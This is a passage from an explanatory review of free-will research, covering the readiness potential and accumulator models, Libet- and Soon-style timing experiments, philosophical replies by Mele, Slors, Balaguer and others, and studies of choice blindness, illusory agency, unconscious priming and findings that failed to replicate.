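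The signal also depends on what people expect their movement to achieve. In *The Readiness Potential Reflects the Reliability of Action Consequence*, it peaked at 11.3 microvolts when pressing a button always had the same result and at 9.5 when the result varied. In *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*, a study of 36 people, Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025) also linked the signal to predicting an action's result. Random fluctuations alone should not depend on what a button does, but these findings do not rule out the accumulator model. Expecting a particular result could strengthen the push towards pressing, or add a second signal to the fluctuations.

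*Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) compared people who chose when to skip a boring wait with people who skipped on instruction. Recordings from different trials became more alike before the self-chosen skips, which suggests a consistent process of preparation. The accumulator model can reproduce this result, but only with the extra assumption that noise decreases before people act.

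### Simulated neurons and interrupted movements

Individual neurons respond within milliseconds, so it is not obvious how they could produce fluctuations that last for seconds. *Is the cortical dynamics ergodic?* (2025) shows mathematically that slow fluctuations arise in networks where some connections between neurons run in both directions. The paper is not about movement, but Jake Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz applied a similar idea to movement in 2024. They simulated spontaneous activity in simple networks of neurons, according to Chapman University's *The Signals in Your Brain*. Their networks contained clusters of strongly connected neurons with slow-acting connections, and produced ramps that began about two seconds before activity crossed a threshold.

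In these simulations, neurons that ramped together had fired in similar patterns before the ramp began. Gavenas and colleagues found the same thing in recordings of neurons in the human medial frontal cortex. This match supports the model more directly than fitting an averaged curve does, though other kinds of network might also behave this way. Griffin, Schurger and Garagnani (2025), in *Spontaneous emergence of slow ramping prior to decision states*, obtained similar ramps from a network modelled on the frontal and temporal areas of the brain.

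In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) tested whether people are aware of the readiness potential, the early ramp in brain activity. Twenty-four people pressed a key whenever they liked after about three seconds. On some trials they heard a tone, which meant they should hold still and then say whether they had been preparing to move. In the last quarter of a second before the tone, the readiness potential was no stronger when they said yes than when they said no.

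A ramp did appear before the tone on trials where people failed to stop in time. When Gavenas and colleagues counted those trials as "yes" answers, the readiness potential seemed linked to awareness. They suggest that some earlier experiments showed such a link because they mixed these trials with actual "yes" answers. In their typing experiment, Huang and colleagues also found a stronger signal before people reported an intention, so the question is still open. However, preparing to type a particular word may differ from preparing to press a key at no particular time.

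Gavenas and colleagues compared their results with several models. If the ramp followed an unconscious decision, and people said yes whenever that decision had already happened, the signal should have been stronger before a yes, but it was not. The accumulator model makes the same wrong prediction if people answer according to how high their brain activity was when the tone sounded. It fits the results only if people answer according to whether the activity kept rising just after the tone. Gavenas and colleagues borrowed that rule from research on how people judge their confidence, but did not test it independently. The results count against a simple version of the early-decision account more clearly than they support the accumulator model.

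### What crossing the threshold would be

If the accumulator model is right, no decision to move has happened when the readiness potential begins. Schurger and colleagues place the "neural decision to move now" at the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the button press. Their participants reported an urge at about the same time. W could therefore be fairly accurate, and Libet's long gap would come from comparing W with the start of the readiness potential instead of with the decision.

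The similar timing does not make the crossing conscious. Schurger and colleagues distinguish the crossing from the conscious decision, and their model leaves open how the two are related. The feeling of deciding might be how the person experiences the crossing, an effect of it, or something people partly work out after they move. The timing cannot show which is right, especially since Schurger and colleagues did not observe the crossing itself. They inferred its time from when activity shifted most sharply towards the side of the brain that controls the hand.

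It is also debatable whether the crossing is a decision. Participants knew they would press the button once on every trial. *The performance of mind* argues that they had consciously decided to move before the readiness potential began, and that only their awareness of the exact timing came late. The shop manager likewise made her decision when she adopted the rule about eight customers, and she just carries it out when she opens the till. On this view, the push in the model comes from something participants had consciously agreed to do.

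However, the manager's rule tells her when to act, and participants had no such rule. Something still had to settle that they would move at that moment, and in the model the threshold crossing does that. The crossing could count as a proximal decision even if the person can still stop the movement, since people can change their minds after deciding. But it would settle very little, because the participant had no reason to prefer that moment to one half a second later.

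When a person chooses between charities, the version of the model that Maoz and colleagues use makes the push towards each charity depend on how much she values it, so the winner usually reflects her reasons. The case for calling the threshold crossing her decision is much stronger here, even if she cannot say exactly when it happened.

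## What timing experiments can test under each definition of free will

If crossing the threshold is a decision to move, and Libet's students crossed it before they were aware of deciding, then people sometimes decide unconsciously when to flex a wrist. Concluding that nobody has free will takes several more steps, and experiments can check only some of them.

### Mele's version of the sceptical argument

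Mele (2018), in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, sets out the steps and labels them F1 to F4:

- F1. In Libet-style experiments, people make all the decisions under study unconsciously.
- F2. So people probably make all their decisions to act unconsciously.
- F3. A person makes a decision freely only if she makes it consciously.
- F4. So probably nobody makes any decision to act freely.

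F1 rests partly on measurement. Researchers record brain activity and ask people to report W, but F1 also depends on interpreting the early activity as a decision, and the accumulator model gives a reason to doubt that interpretation. F2 generalises from flexing a wrist or pressing a button to choices of every kind. F3 is a claim about what a free decision is, so no brain recording could confirm or refute it. F4 follows from F2 and F3.

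Mele doubts F1, but he argues mainly against F2. Libet's students had no reason to prefer one moment to another, so they had nothing to think about. Someone tempted to cheat on her taxes cares whether she cheats or pays, and she may well think it over first. Mele suggests that such thinking makes a person more likely to be conscious of her decision when she makes it. He compares F2 to concluding that all golf courses have a portrait of Donald Trump after finding one at every course Trump owns.

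Schlosser explains in *Free Will and the Unconscious Precursors of Choice* that Libet generalised his findings because he thought all decisions must eventually act through the brain's mechanisms for starting movements. A woman may think carefully about resigning from her job, but she still has to move her fingers to send the email. If such movements always start unconsciously, the last stage of everything she does on purpose also starts unconsciously.

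But it wouldn't follow that she decided to resign unconsciously. Libet's own students had consciously agreed to make a certain movement within a certain time, and they did so. His argument may therefore support a general claim about how movements start, but it does not support F2, which is about all decisions.

Schlosser thinks critics have dismissed Libet too quickly. In his view, if brain activity specific to a movement begins before the person consciously intends to move, that is enough to suggest that she did not consciously start the movement, whether or not the activity counts as a decision. This is a problem for anyone who thinks free will requires the power to start actions consciously. However, the accumulator model casts doubt on whether the early activity is specific to a coming movement.

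### Noticing an intention and forming one

In *Two Distinctions That Help to Chart the Interplay Between Conscious and Unconscious Volition*, Slors (2019) separates intentions that people only notice, such as a wish for a particular ice cream, from intentions they consciously form, such as a plan for a trip. When a woman plans a family holiday, an unconscious preference may still lead her to choose France over Italy, but she would not have had that choice if she had not consciously worked on the options.

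Conscious deliberation could not have produced the intentions of Libet's students, so the students could only notice them. Slors concludes that Libet's results should not have surprised anyone. This reasoning explains why the intentions arose unconsciously, but it does not predict how long the process takes or how soon people can notice it.

Slors also identifies an assumption about the self in the sceptical argument. According to that argument, a person's conscious intentions are her own but do not control what she does, so she does not control what she does. This follows only if no other intentions are her own. Harris made much the same assumption when he identified himself with the conscious witness of his thoughts. Someone who regards her unconscious preference for France as her own can accept everything Libet measured and still say that she was in control.

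A conscious intention can also affect an action without coming just before it. Slors uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. Flipping a switch triggers a light, but only because an electrician has wired the switch to the bulb. The wiring is the structuring cause. Similarly, a driver who has just paid a large fine may decide to brake at yellow lights from now on. Weeks later, because of that decision, a yellow light triggers her braking before she has thought about it. The students' agreement to take part in Libet's experiment may also have been a structuring cause of their movements, with fluctuations in the brain as the trigger.

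### What would count against each definition

Under F3, a decision must be conscious to be free, but F3 does not specify what a conscious decision has to do, and many philosophers reject it. The table lists nine views of what free will requires. The "whole brain" view is Dennett's, and the last two are libertarian.

| What free will requires | What would count against people having it | Has anyone run that test? | What the data show so far |
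|---|---|---|---|
| Consciously starting each act | Preparation for a particular act begins before the person consciously intends it | Yes, for simple movements, but W may be inaccurate | Some evidence against it for spontaneous movements; habits often lack a conscious start |
| A conscious proximal decision that causes the act | The act happens in the same way when only the conscious decision changes | No | Timing alone cannot settle it |
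| A conscious distal plan that guides later acts | People who make a plan act no differently from people who don't | Yes, but not in timing experiments | Specific plans change what people do |
| The power of veto | People can never stop once they are aware of an urge, or unconscious activity settles every veto | Only in part: people stopped when they saw a signal | People can stop until about 200 milliseconds before moving; brain activity also precedes some decisions to hold back |
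| Responding to reasons | People choose the same way whatever reasons they have | Not in Libet's experiment; the charity experiment came closer | Deliberate choices between charities matched earlier ratings 91% of the time |
| Acting on desires one endorses | People mostly act on desires they reject and cannot change this | No timing experiment has asked about endorsement | Nothing either way |
| Control by the whole brain, conscious or not | Processes that the person cannot regulate, even indirectly, produce her choices | No | Early brain activity is what this view would expect |
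| Some torn decisions that nothing unconscious tilts | Unconscious activity tilts every decision in a large, random sample of torn decisions | No | A slight early bias in choices between buttons |
| The person herself causing an undetermined decision | Earlier events determine every decision | No | No such determination found; failure to predict a choice would not show that the person caused it |

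Libet's results most directly threaten the requirement that a person consciously start each act, but that requirement was implausible anyway. As Balaguer points out, nobody decides to take the 43rd step of a walk through the park.

It is much harder to test whether a conscious decision *causes* a movement. Some writers have argued that conscious intentions cannot cause movements because unconscious brain events cause the intentions. Mele answers that a burning fuse causes a firecracker to explode even though someone lit the fuse. A conscious decision could likewise cause a movement even if unconscious brain events caused the decision.

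If free will requires conscious decisions to cause movements, it would be threatened by evidence that early brain activity causes the decision and the movement separately. The decision would then precede the movement without causing it, as a falling barometer precedes a storm. Timing experiments cannot distinguish this from a case in which the brain activity causes the decision and the decision causes the movement, because the order of events is the same. Researchers would have to change the decision while leaving the other preparations alone, and see whether the movement changed too.

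Even that result could mislead. Mele imagines a man named Billy whose sister drives him to work, getting him there at noon. If she had not driven him, his brother would have, and Billy would have arrived at the same time, but it was still his sister who got him there. Similarly, if a movement went ahead without a conscious decision, that might only mean the brain has a second way of producing it.

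Lavazza (2019), in *Why Cognitive Sciences Do Not Prove That Free Will Is an Epiphenomenon*, borrows from Nahmias a distinction between two claims. The first is that the brain systems involved in conscious decisions do not produce behavior, which experiments could support or count against. The second is that these systems do produce behavior, but the conscious states themselves contribute nothing beyond what the neurons do. Mele thinks scientists cannot test a claim of this second kind, because they cannot separate a conscious intention from the brain activity that accompanies it to see what each does alone.

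The evidence about distal plans is more favorable. In *Why We Have Free Will* (Scientific American, 2015), Eddy Nahmias describes how Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues studied two groups of dieters. One group only aimed to lose weight. The other also made a conscious plan to ignore thoughts about tempting foods whenever they came to mind, and ate less of those foods than the first group. But the study did not compare conscious plans with unconscious ones, so it cannot show how much of the plan's effect was due to its being conscious.

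Timing experiments are least able to test the view that the self is the whole brain. On this view, the activity that Soon and colleagues found in the frontopolar cortex ten seconds before a choice belongs to the participant, so it shows only that she began choosing early. Finding it even earlier would make no difference. A study would count against this view only if it showed that she could not regulate the activity, for example by practising or changing her plans.

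### What 60% accuracy means

Soon and colleagues could predict whether someone would press the left or the right button with up to about 60% accuracy. Information theory measures how much such a prediction reveals. Suppose people press each button equally often, and the predictions are right 60% of the time for both. Without the scan, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the next press, as with a fair coin. With the scan, the remaining uncertainty is:

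H = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4) ≈ 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971 bits

At about 60% accuracy, Soon's scans remove about 0.03 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about each press. An accuracy of 70% would remove about 0.12 bits, and 90% would remove 0.53. Someone who used the scans to bet on 100 presses could expect to win about 60 times, compared with 50 by guessing.

It is tempting to conclude from such a small number that the choices were not determined, but the number doesn't show that either. At least three different situations would produce 60% accuracy:

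- Early activity gives every press a slight lean, making one button 60% likely and the other 40%.
- Early activity settles one press in five, and researchers read all of those correctly. The other presses are still even, so researchers get half of them right by guessing. Overall, they are right 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of the time.
- Early activity settles every press, but the scanner picks it up so poorly that researchers read it correctly only 60% of the time.

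If a perfect scanner never predicted more than 60% of presses correctly, that would rule out the last of these. Even then, a later event, or activity in a part of the brain outside the scan, could have determined each press.

The early activity may reflect past choices rather than the coming one. Roskies and Nahmias (2016) point out in *“Local determination”, even if we could find it* that people trying to choose at random tend to keep track of their earlier choices. After pressing left three times, a participant may be more likely to press right. A scan that detected her brain's record of the earlier presses would therefore help to predict the next one.

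A real early bias, whatever its source, would be a bigger problem for Balaguer's theory than for one based on reasons-responsiveness. A torn decision fails Balaguer's test if something unconscious makes one option even 60% likely. If every torn decision has such a bias, his kind of free will does not exist.

A philosopher who thinks freedom depends on responding to reasons can accept the bias. The participant has no reason to prefer either button, so the bias does not override any reasons. An experimenter could test whether she responds to reasons by offering her £20 to press left when her brain activity is biased towards the right button. If she presses left, the bias has not deprived her of the control that matters on this view. If she wants the money but presses right anyway, there is reason to doubt that she has that control.

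### Balaguer's replies

Balaguer replies to Libet that the readiness potential might help cause a torn decision to *occur* without influencing which option the person chooses. For instance, when the woman with two job options reaches her deadline, earlier brain activity could ensure that she makes up her mind then, but leave open which job she takes.

This reply fits Libet's own experiment badly. His students had already agreed to move and had only to choose when. If the readiness potential caused the decision to occur when it did, it settled that choice. Balaguer could answer more simply that nobody feels torn between moving now and moving half a second later, so the students' choices were not torn decisions.

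The experiment by Soon and colleagues seems harder for Balaguer to answer, because the early activity predicted which button people chose. He suggests that some of them had unconsciously picked a button in advance. If you tell people that they will have to choose between the numbers 1 and 2 in a minute, but mustn't choose yet, some will think of a number straight away. Others may do so without noticing. If participants stored a plan like this on a fifth of the trials, and it later determined their choice, the predictions would be right 60% of the time.

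He gives two more reasons to prefer this explanation to the idea that the early activity was the start of the decision. First, the brain regions involved are known to form and store plans. Second, people can make decisions in less than half a second, so one that took seven to ten seconds would be surprisingly slow.

These are good reasons to doubt that the participants were already deciding, but they do not show that four-fifths of the choices were free of early influence. Balaguer considers the limits of brain scanning a less plausible explanation for the low accuracy. But each fMRI measurement combines the activity of many thousands of neurons, so a scan could easily miss a lot.

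However, Balaguer needs only some torn decisions to be free of unconscious influence, and Soon's results do not rule that out. He says that to change his mind, researchers would have to locate torn decisions in the brain, observe a reasonably large random sample of ordinary ones and find an unconscious influence on every one. No one can do this yet. Pressing one of two buttons is also a poor substitute for a torn decision such as choosing between two jobs, because few people feel torn about which button to press.

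### Whether neuroscience could refute libertarianism

Roskies and Nahmias had each argued in earlier work that neuroscience cannot establish the kind of determinism that worries libertarians. That determinism concerns the whole universe, and a brain is only a small part of the universe and constantly receives input from the rest.

Fischborn (2016), in *Libet-Style Experiments, Neuroscience, and Libertarian Free Will*, replies that a much weaker claim would be enough to threaten libertarian free will. This claim, which Fischborn calls "local determination", is that whenever a certain pattern of activity occurs in anyone's brain, that person then makes a certain decision, for example to press a particular button. On Roderick Chisholm's view, such a decision would not be free, because the person could not have decided otherwise. It could still be free on Kane's view if it came from a character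 the person had formed through earlier undetermined choices. To refute Kane as well, neuroscientists would need to show that every choice follows from some such pattern.

Fischborn thinks existing studies fall well short of supporting even the weaker claim. Libet's equipment saved a recording only when a student moved, so it could not have detected readiness potentials that led to no decision. In Soon's experiment, about 40% of the time people pressed a different button from the one their brain activity predicted, so that activity did not determine their choice.

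In a better experiment, researchers might produce a pattern of brain activity artificially and see whether the same decision always follows. Or they might predict a choice in real time and ask the person to switch, as John-Dylan Haynes, the senior author of Soon's study, has proposed. In 2012, Uri Maoz and colleagues predicted with over 68% accuracy which hand people would raise, half a second before the signal to do so. But they didn't record when people decided, so some may already have made up their minds by then.

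If people in Haynes's proposed experiment did switch, that would show that later events could still change their choice after the early pattern appeared. But asking people to switch gives them a new reason to do so, and the pattern might still determine what they do when nobody interferes.

Roskies and Nahmias doubt that neuroscientists will ever find laws of this kind for decisions that matter. A few connected neurons might always fire in the same order, but a decision takes more than a few neurons. A network large enough to produce a decision receives so much input from elsewhere that its exact state will probably never recur. Two people may also reach the same decision through quite different neural activity.

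They add that some determination would not undermine free will. A driver sees a yellow light, decides to go through and accelerates. A moment later she is moving too fast to stop, but she may still have been free when she decided. Similarly, the last stage of brain activity before a decision might make the decision inevitable even though the person could have influenced the earlier stages.

Fischborn (2017), in *Neuroscience and the possibility of locally determined choices*, agrees that such laws are unlikely. He was claiming only that neuroscience is the right science to discover them if they exist, just as physics is the right science to discover whether time travel is possible. This leaves little disagreement about the evidence. The driver's case also shows why a single law of this kind might not refute even Chisholm. If the pattern occurred only after the driver had almost made up her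 mind, a libertarian could say that the free part of the decision came earlier.

Some libertarians think that only a limited set of decisions can be free. László Bernáth, in *Why Libet-Style Experiments Cannot Refute All Forms of Libertarianism*, calls this restrictive libertarianism. He argues that the usual experiments cannot refute it because they study choices between equally good options, and these libertarians consider such choices irrelevant to free will. A fair test would need decisions that both sides agree in advance could be free. Choosing between charities comes closer to this than moving a wrist does, but few people would find it as hard as deciding whether to leave a marriage.

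### Whether changing the definition dodges the evidence

Libet's experiments seemed to show that people do not consciously start their actions, and philosophers responded that free will had never required them to. Schlosser defines free will as the ability to do otherwise without constraints such as coercion. This definition does not require a power to initiate actions, and he presents it as an advantage that no Libet-style experiment could count against free will in this sense. A sceptic may find this response too convenient and suspect that Schlosser chose the definition because experiments could not threaten it.

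Ryle argued in 1949 that a voluntary act cannot always need an earlier act of will. Frankfurt proposed his account of endorsement in 1971, and Watson published his alternative in 1975. Libet's study of W appeared in 1983, so none of them could have chosen his view to avoid its results. Their reasons for these views would still apply if W had come before the readiness potential.

Even if timing experiments don't threaten free will under a given definition, other evidence could. If people's choices hardly changed when their reasons did, or if the reasons they gave had little to do with what moved them, their responsiveness to reasons would be in doubt, however early they became aware of deciding. Nahmias accepts some of this, and thinks people have less free will than they tend to believe because they cannot resist influences they don't know about.

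Philosophers also may not have changed the ordinary meaning of "free will". Nahmias and colleagues asked students to imagine a woman named Jill, who wears a brain scanner for a month while scientists correctly predict everything she thinks and does. 87% of the students said that she still had free will. But they may have assumed that the scanner was picking up Jill's conscious reasoning, as Nahmias suggests. They might have answered differently if the scientists had known each choice before she began to think about it.

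The sceptic is right that if people feel they consciously start each movement, but unconscious activity starts it, the feeling is misleading under any definition of free will. Ota (2020), in *Neuroscientific Threat to Free Will as Non-Veridicality of Agentive Experience*, argues that we should understand the threat from Libet-style experiments this way. A compatibilist can admit that the feeling is wrong but deny that responsibility depends on it, just as someone can be wrong about how her memory works and still remember things.

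Some writers let the science influence the definition. Lavazza begins with a demanding definition that combines the ability to do otherwise, control over one's choices and responsiveness to reasons. He then suggests working with a thinner one, conscious control, partly because it suits laboratory data. Racine (2017), in *A Proposal for a Scientifically-Informed and Instrumentalist Account of Free Will*, wants research to keep enriching the concept rather than test whether anything matches a fixed one. Both proposals could make research more productive, but a kind of control that is easy to measure may not be the kind that responsibility requires.

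Balaguer defines one kind of freedom and asks whether people have it. He considers which kind deserves the name "free will" a "purely semantic question". This is a sensible way to organise research, and it stops people from arguing when they mean different things by the term. It is less helpful to a court, which needs to know which kind of control makes a long prison sentence fair.

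## Experiments on unconscious influences and mistaken self-explanation

If free will depends on responding to reasons, what leads people to choose matters more than when the choice begins. Psychologists study this by changing something that people would not count as a reason and checking whether their choices change too. The papers Mudrik and colleagues reviewed fall into four groups, according to what the experimenters changed.

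| What the experimenters changed | Some reported effects |
|---|---|
| The wording or setting of the choice | People were less willing to buy another theatre ticket after losing a ticket than after losing the same amount of cash. More people chose an option when it was the default, even for organ donation. |
| Details that should be irrelevant | Defendants' race and gender affected their sentences. |
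| The state of the person choosing | Surgeons scheduled fewer operations towards the end of the day. Sleep-deprived people treated others less fairly. |
| Whether people could perceive something relevant | Hidden images of a national flag led people to vote for more central parties. |

In the first three groups, people generally had all the relevant information but did not know how it affected them. This was also the most common gap in people's knowledge across the papers. It is hard to correct by paying attention. The voter in the polling booth could study the candidate's face for an hour and still not learn how it affected her preference, because researchers discover such effects by comparing many people.

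### Shoppers who misexplained their choices

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported the best-known experiments on this problem in 1977. In one, they asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked whether position could have affected it, nearly everyone said no, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

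The shoppers were wrong about why they chose as they did, but the position of the stockings did not make them act against their reasons, because the four pairs were identical and they had no good reason to prefer one over another.

In another experiment, 81 male students memorised pairs of words and then answered some apparently unrelated questions. Learning "ocean–moon", for example, was supposed to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When the researchers asked directly, about a third agreed that the words had probably affected them.

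These figures also cannot show which students the cue influenced. If 20 students in 100 gave the expected answer, about ten of them would have given it without the cue. A student who said he answered "Tide" because his mother used it may have been right, since he could have been one of those ten. Similarly, proof that candidates' faces affect elections would not show that a face affected any particular voter.

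Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little direct access to the processes behind their choices and mostly explain those choices by working out a plausible cause. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking experiment tested whether people knew what had caused their decision, not whether they were aware of the decision process itself. A shopper might correctly report that she compared the pairs and that the last one seemed softest, without knowing why it seemed softest. This objection defends introspection, but it doesn't help the voter, whose problem is that she doesn't know what made one candidate seem better.

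People explain their choices more accurately when researchers ask them about the reasons they were weighing. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. Each option had nine features, such as the size of the home and the amount of traffic nearby. Participants then rated how much each feature had counted for them, and the researchers compared these ratings with the weights that best explained the participants' choices.

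The average correlation between the two sets of weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the participants in the studies of homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when those participants were excluded. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices were less accurate about the weights than the participant was, which suggests that participants were not just inferring their preferences from their choices.

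These results are compatible with the stocking experiment. Morris and colleagues told people which features might matter and asked about those, whereas the shoppers would have had to notice an influence they did not regard as a reason. People can therefore know a good deal about which reasons influenced them and still miss other influences.

### People who defended a choice they had not made

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a card trick that can show when an individual's explanation is wrong, which group averages cannot. The experimenters showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the trials, they secretly swapped the photographs, handed the person the rejected one and asked why he or she had chosen it.

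People immediately noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%). Including those they mentioned later, they noticed no more than 26%. On average, they explained the switched photographs with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the faces they had really chosen. Some people pointed to a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave what must have been their original reason, such as a smile, even though the woman in the switched photograph looked solemn.

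Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, also found it with jam and tea. People tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose one. They then explained their choice while sampling what they thought was the same product, but the researchers had secretly switched the contents of the containers. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

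If people really did not notice the switch, they were inventing reasons without knowing it, and a sincere, fluent explanation is weak evidence of why someone made a choice. It would not follow that the original choice had no reasons behind it, or that people usually invent the reasons they give.

However, people may notice a switch and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this in two computer experiments with 64 people. In the first, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and each was shown the wrong photograph eight times. They reported 56% of the switches at once. After the researchers explained the trick, participants could pick out most of the others, which brought the total to 92%.

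Participants rarely picked out photographs that had not been switched, so they were not just guessing. Their pupils also widened after switches they had not reported at the time, as pupils tend to do when people are surprised. Ten participants had not mentioned any switch during the task, and nine said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. One of them was audibly surprised by the first two but still gave reasons for choosing them.

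This is strong evidence that silence is a poor measure of choice blindness. The second experiment, in which 23 people judged black-and-white faces, weakens the original claim less. Participants reported 72% of the switches at the time or afterwards, but missed about a quarter. Their pupils widened even at the switches they missed, although pupils can react to something a person has not consciously noticed. Eight switches in a computer task may also make people more suspicious than three switches by a skilled card handler. Choice blindness probably occurs, but less often than the 13% figure suggests, and some of the invented reasons may have come from people who were just being cooperative.

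### Feeling that one caused a movement

Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley (1999) asked whether people can also be mistaken about having acted. Two people sat at a table with their fingertips on a small board attached to a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor slowly around a picture of about 50 small objects, stopping every 30 seconds or so. After each stop, they rated it from 0 (they had allowed it to happen) to 100 (they had intended it).

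One of the two was working for the experimenters. On four trials this accomplice steered the cursor to a particular object, such as a swan, and stopped it there. The real participant heard the object's name over headphones 30 seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it.

The 51 participants gave these forced stops an average rating of 52, only slightly below the 56 they gave to stops the accomplice had left to them. They also rated a forced stop as more intended when they heard the word one or five seconds beforehand than when they heard it much earlier or just afterwards.

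According to Nahmias (2005), Wegner drew from such results the theory that people feel a thought caused an action when the thought came just before the action and matched it, and the action had no other obvious cause. Wegner concludes that the feeling of conscious will comes from the mind interpreting itself and does not reveal how the action came about. He and Wheatley compare this feeling to a magic trick, in which the audience seems to see a rabbit come out of an empty hat because the magician has hidden the real sequence of events.

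The experiment gives only modest support even to the claim about feelings. The accomplice often failed to force the right stop, so the researchers had usable ratings from only 27 to 40 people at each timing, and from only eight people at all four. The participants were also helping to move the board, and many said they had been looking for the objects they heard named. Someone who was looking for a swan when the jointly held cursor stopped on one could reasonably give a rating near the middle of the scale.

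Wegner and another colleague also found the opposite mistake, in which people attribute their own actions to someone else. Participants pressed "yes" or "no" keys while an accomplice's fingers rested on theirs, and tried to sense which answer the accomplice wanted to give. The questions were easy, and participants answered 87% of them correctly. They gave the accomplice 37% of the credit for the answers, although the accomplice had not heard the questions.

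People can feel that they did something they did not do, or that someone else helped with something they did alone. This doesn't show that conscious intentions never cause actions. In the cursor experiment, the accomplice controlled the stops whatever the participant was thinking, so the experiment could not test whether the participant's intentions normally cause actions. Wegner and Wheatley accept that the feeling of will probably matches the real causes of action some of the time. Their stronger claim, that unconscious mechanisms produce both the thought and the action, needs separate evidence.

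The feeling may still influence what people believe about free will. In *On the Foundations of Beliefs in Free Will*, hidden cues about the result of an action made people feel they had produced the result, which strengthened their belief in free will. This is a problem for anyone who, like the people Harris has in mind, believes in free will because acting feels free.

### Hidden signals to stop

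Libet hoped that stopping a movement would turn out to be a conscious form of control. In *Dissociating consciousness from inhibitory control* (2009), Simon van Gaal and colleagues tested whether a signal that people cannot consciously see could also make them stop. Participants responded quickly to one signal but had to hold back if a stop signal followed. Sometimes the researchers masked the stop signal so that participants were not aware of it. According to *Consciousness and cognitive control*, participants sometimes withheld the response completely after a masked stop signal, and responded more slowly when they failed to withhold it.

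A similar effect appeared in *Frontal cortex mediates unconsciously triggered inhibitory control* (2008), where the hidden signal was an instruction not to start a response. In *The Flexible Nature of Unconscious Cognition*, the meaning of the hidden shapes changed from trial to trial, and the "don't respond" shapes still produced stronger brain responses of the kind linked to holding back. This suggests that participants had not merely learned a reflex to a familiar shape.

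These experiments make it harder to argue that stopping must be conscious, but they do not show that something other than the participant took control. Participants had consciously agreed to stop when they saw a certain signal, and the hidden signal triggered that response, much as the vibrating phone triggered the trained driver to squeeze the steering wheel. The experiments also do not show how people stop themselves without a signal.

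### Findings that did not hold up

Some of the most striking evidence of unconscious influence has failed later tests. According to the theory of ego depletion, self-control draws on a limited resource, so people who have just exercised self-control have less of it left. Two large projects, one in 23 laboratories and the other in 36, together tested more than 5,000 people and did not find the expected loss of self-control.

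A study of parole decisions seemed to show that judges are more lenient at the start of the day and after a food break. Mudrik and colleagues note a later finding that prisoners with a lawyer went first in each session, so the judges may have been responding to better-argued cases. Lavazza discusses an experiment in which students walked more slowly down a corridor after working with words connected to old age, such as "wrinkles" and "Florida". He reports that other researchers have had serious trouble repeating the result.

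Other effects are real but smaller or narrower than they first seemed. Nudges and price anchors have weaker effects in later analyses than in the original studies. Experimenters can bias people towards one brand of drink, but only if those people are already thirsty.

In their 2014 review of unconscious influences on decisions, Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that researchers had not convincingly shown that people were relying on unconscious processes, or that they were unaware of what influenced them. In some of the experiments that Mudrik and colleagues reviewed, researchers did not check awareness on every trial, or checked it in different people from those whose choices they measured. If a few participants glimpsed a supposedly hidden word, they alone could have produced much of the effect.

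Researchers still disagree about whether people can process the meaning of hidden stimuli. *In Search of an Integrative Method to Study Unconscious Processing* (Prieto, Montoro and colleagues, 2025) describes evidence that they can, and the opposing view that most such results come from flawed methods and doubtful assumptions about what counts as unconscious.

A careful retest of a well-known 2003 experiment shows how much the results depend on the method. In the original, people were slower to identify an arrow's direction if a very brief arrow pointing the other way came just before it, although they apparently could not tell which way the brief arrow pointed. But people may do poorly on a hard test only because they have had too little practice or have given up.

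In *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2026) therefore trained six people thoroughly and gave each at least 3,360 trials of each task. They also compared awareness directly with the effect on speed, whereas earlier researchers had often tested the two separately. The first arrow affected speed in much the same way in everyone, but awareness of it varied widely. In three of the six, it affected speed more than awareness could explain, but only when the second arrow followed very soon after the first. This conclusion assumes that the test of awareness was at least as sensitive as the test of speed.

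So unconscious influences can still appear under strict testing, at least in some people. But slowing a key press is very different from changing how someone votes.

### What would make a choice unfree

Mudrik and colleagues describe two findings that would show a choice to be unfree. In the first, a hidden stimulus would make someone choose against her conscious preferences when she had reasons to care about the choice. She would have no hope of control only if she also could not resist the influence after learning about it. In the second, a shopper would keep choosing the product in the middle even though she knew about the bias toward middle products and had a reason to choose another.

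No experiment described here meets either standard. The shoppers were choosing among identical pairs of stockings, so they had no reason to prefer one. In the choice-blindness experiments, the researchers waited until people had chosen and then changed what they received. Van Gaal's participants stopped because they had agreed to. Hidden stimuli most strongly affect arbitrary decisions, such as which button to press. Their effects on deliberate decisions are usually small and often depend on what people already want. Mudrik and colleagues found no evidence that hidden stimuli can override strong convictions, and they cite one study in which people could resist the influence once they knew about it.

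This demanding standard describes the extreme case, in which even a warning would not help. The voter might easily resist the influence of a face if someone warned her, but nobody does, so she cannot use that ability when she chooses. Mudrik and colleagues can agree that this makes her choice less free, even if she passes their standard.

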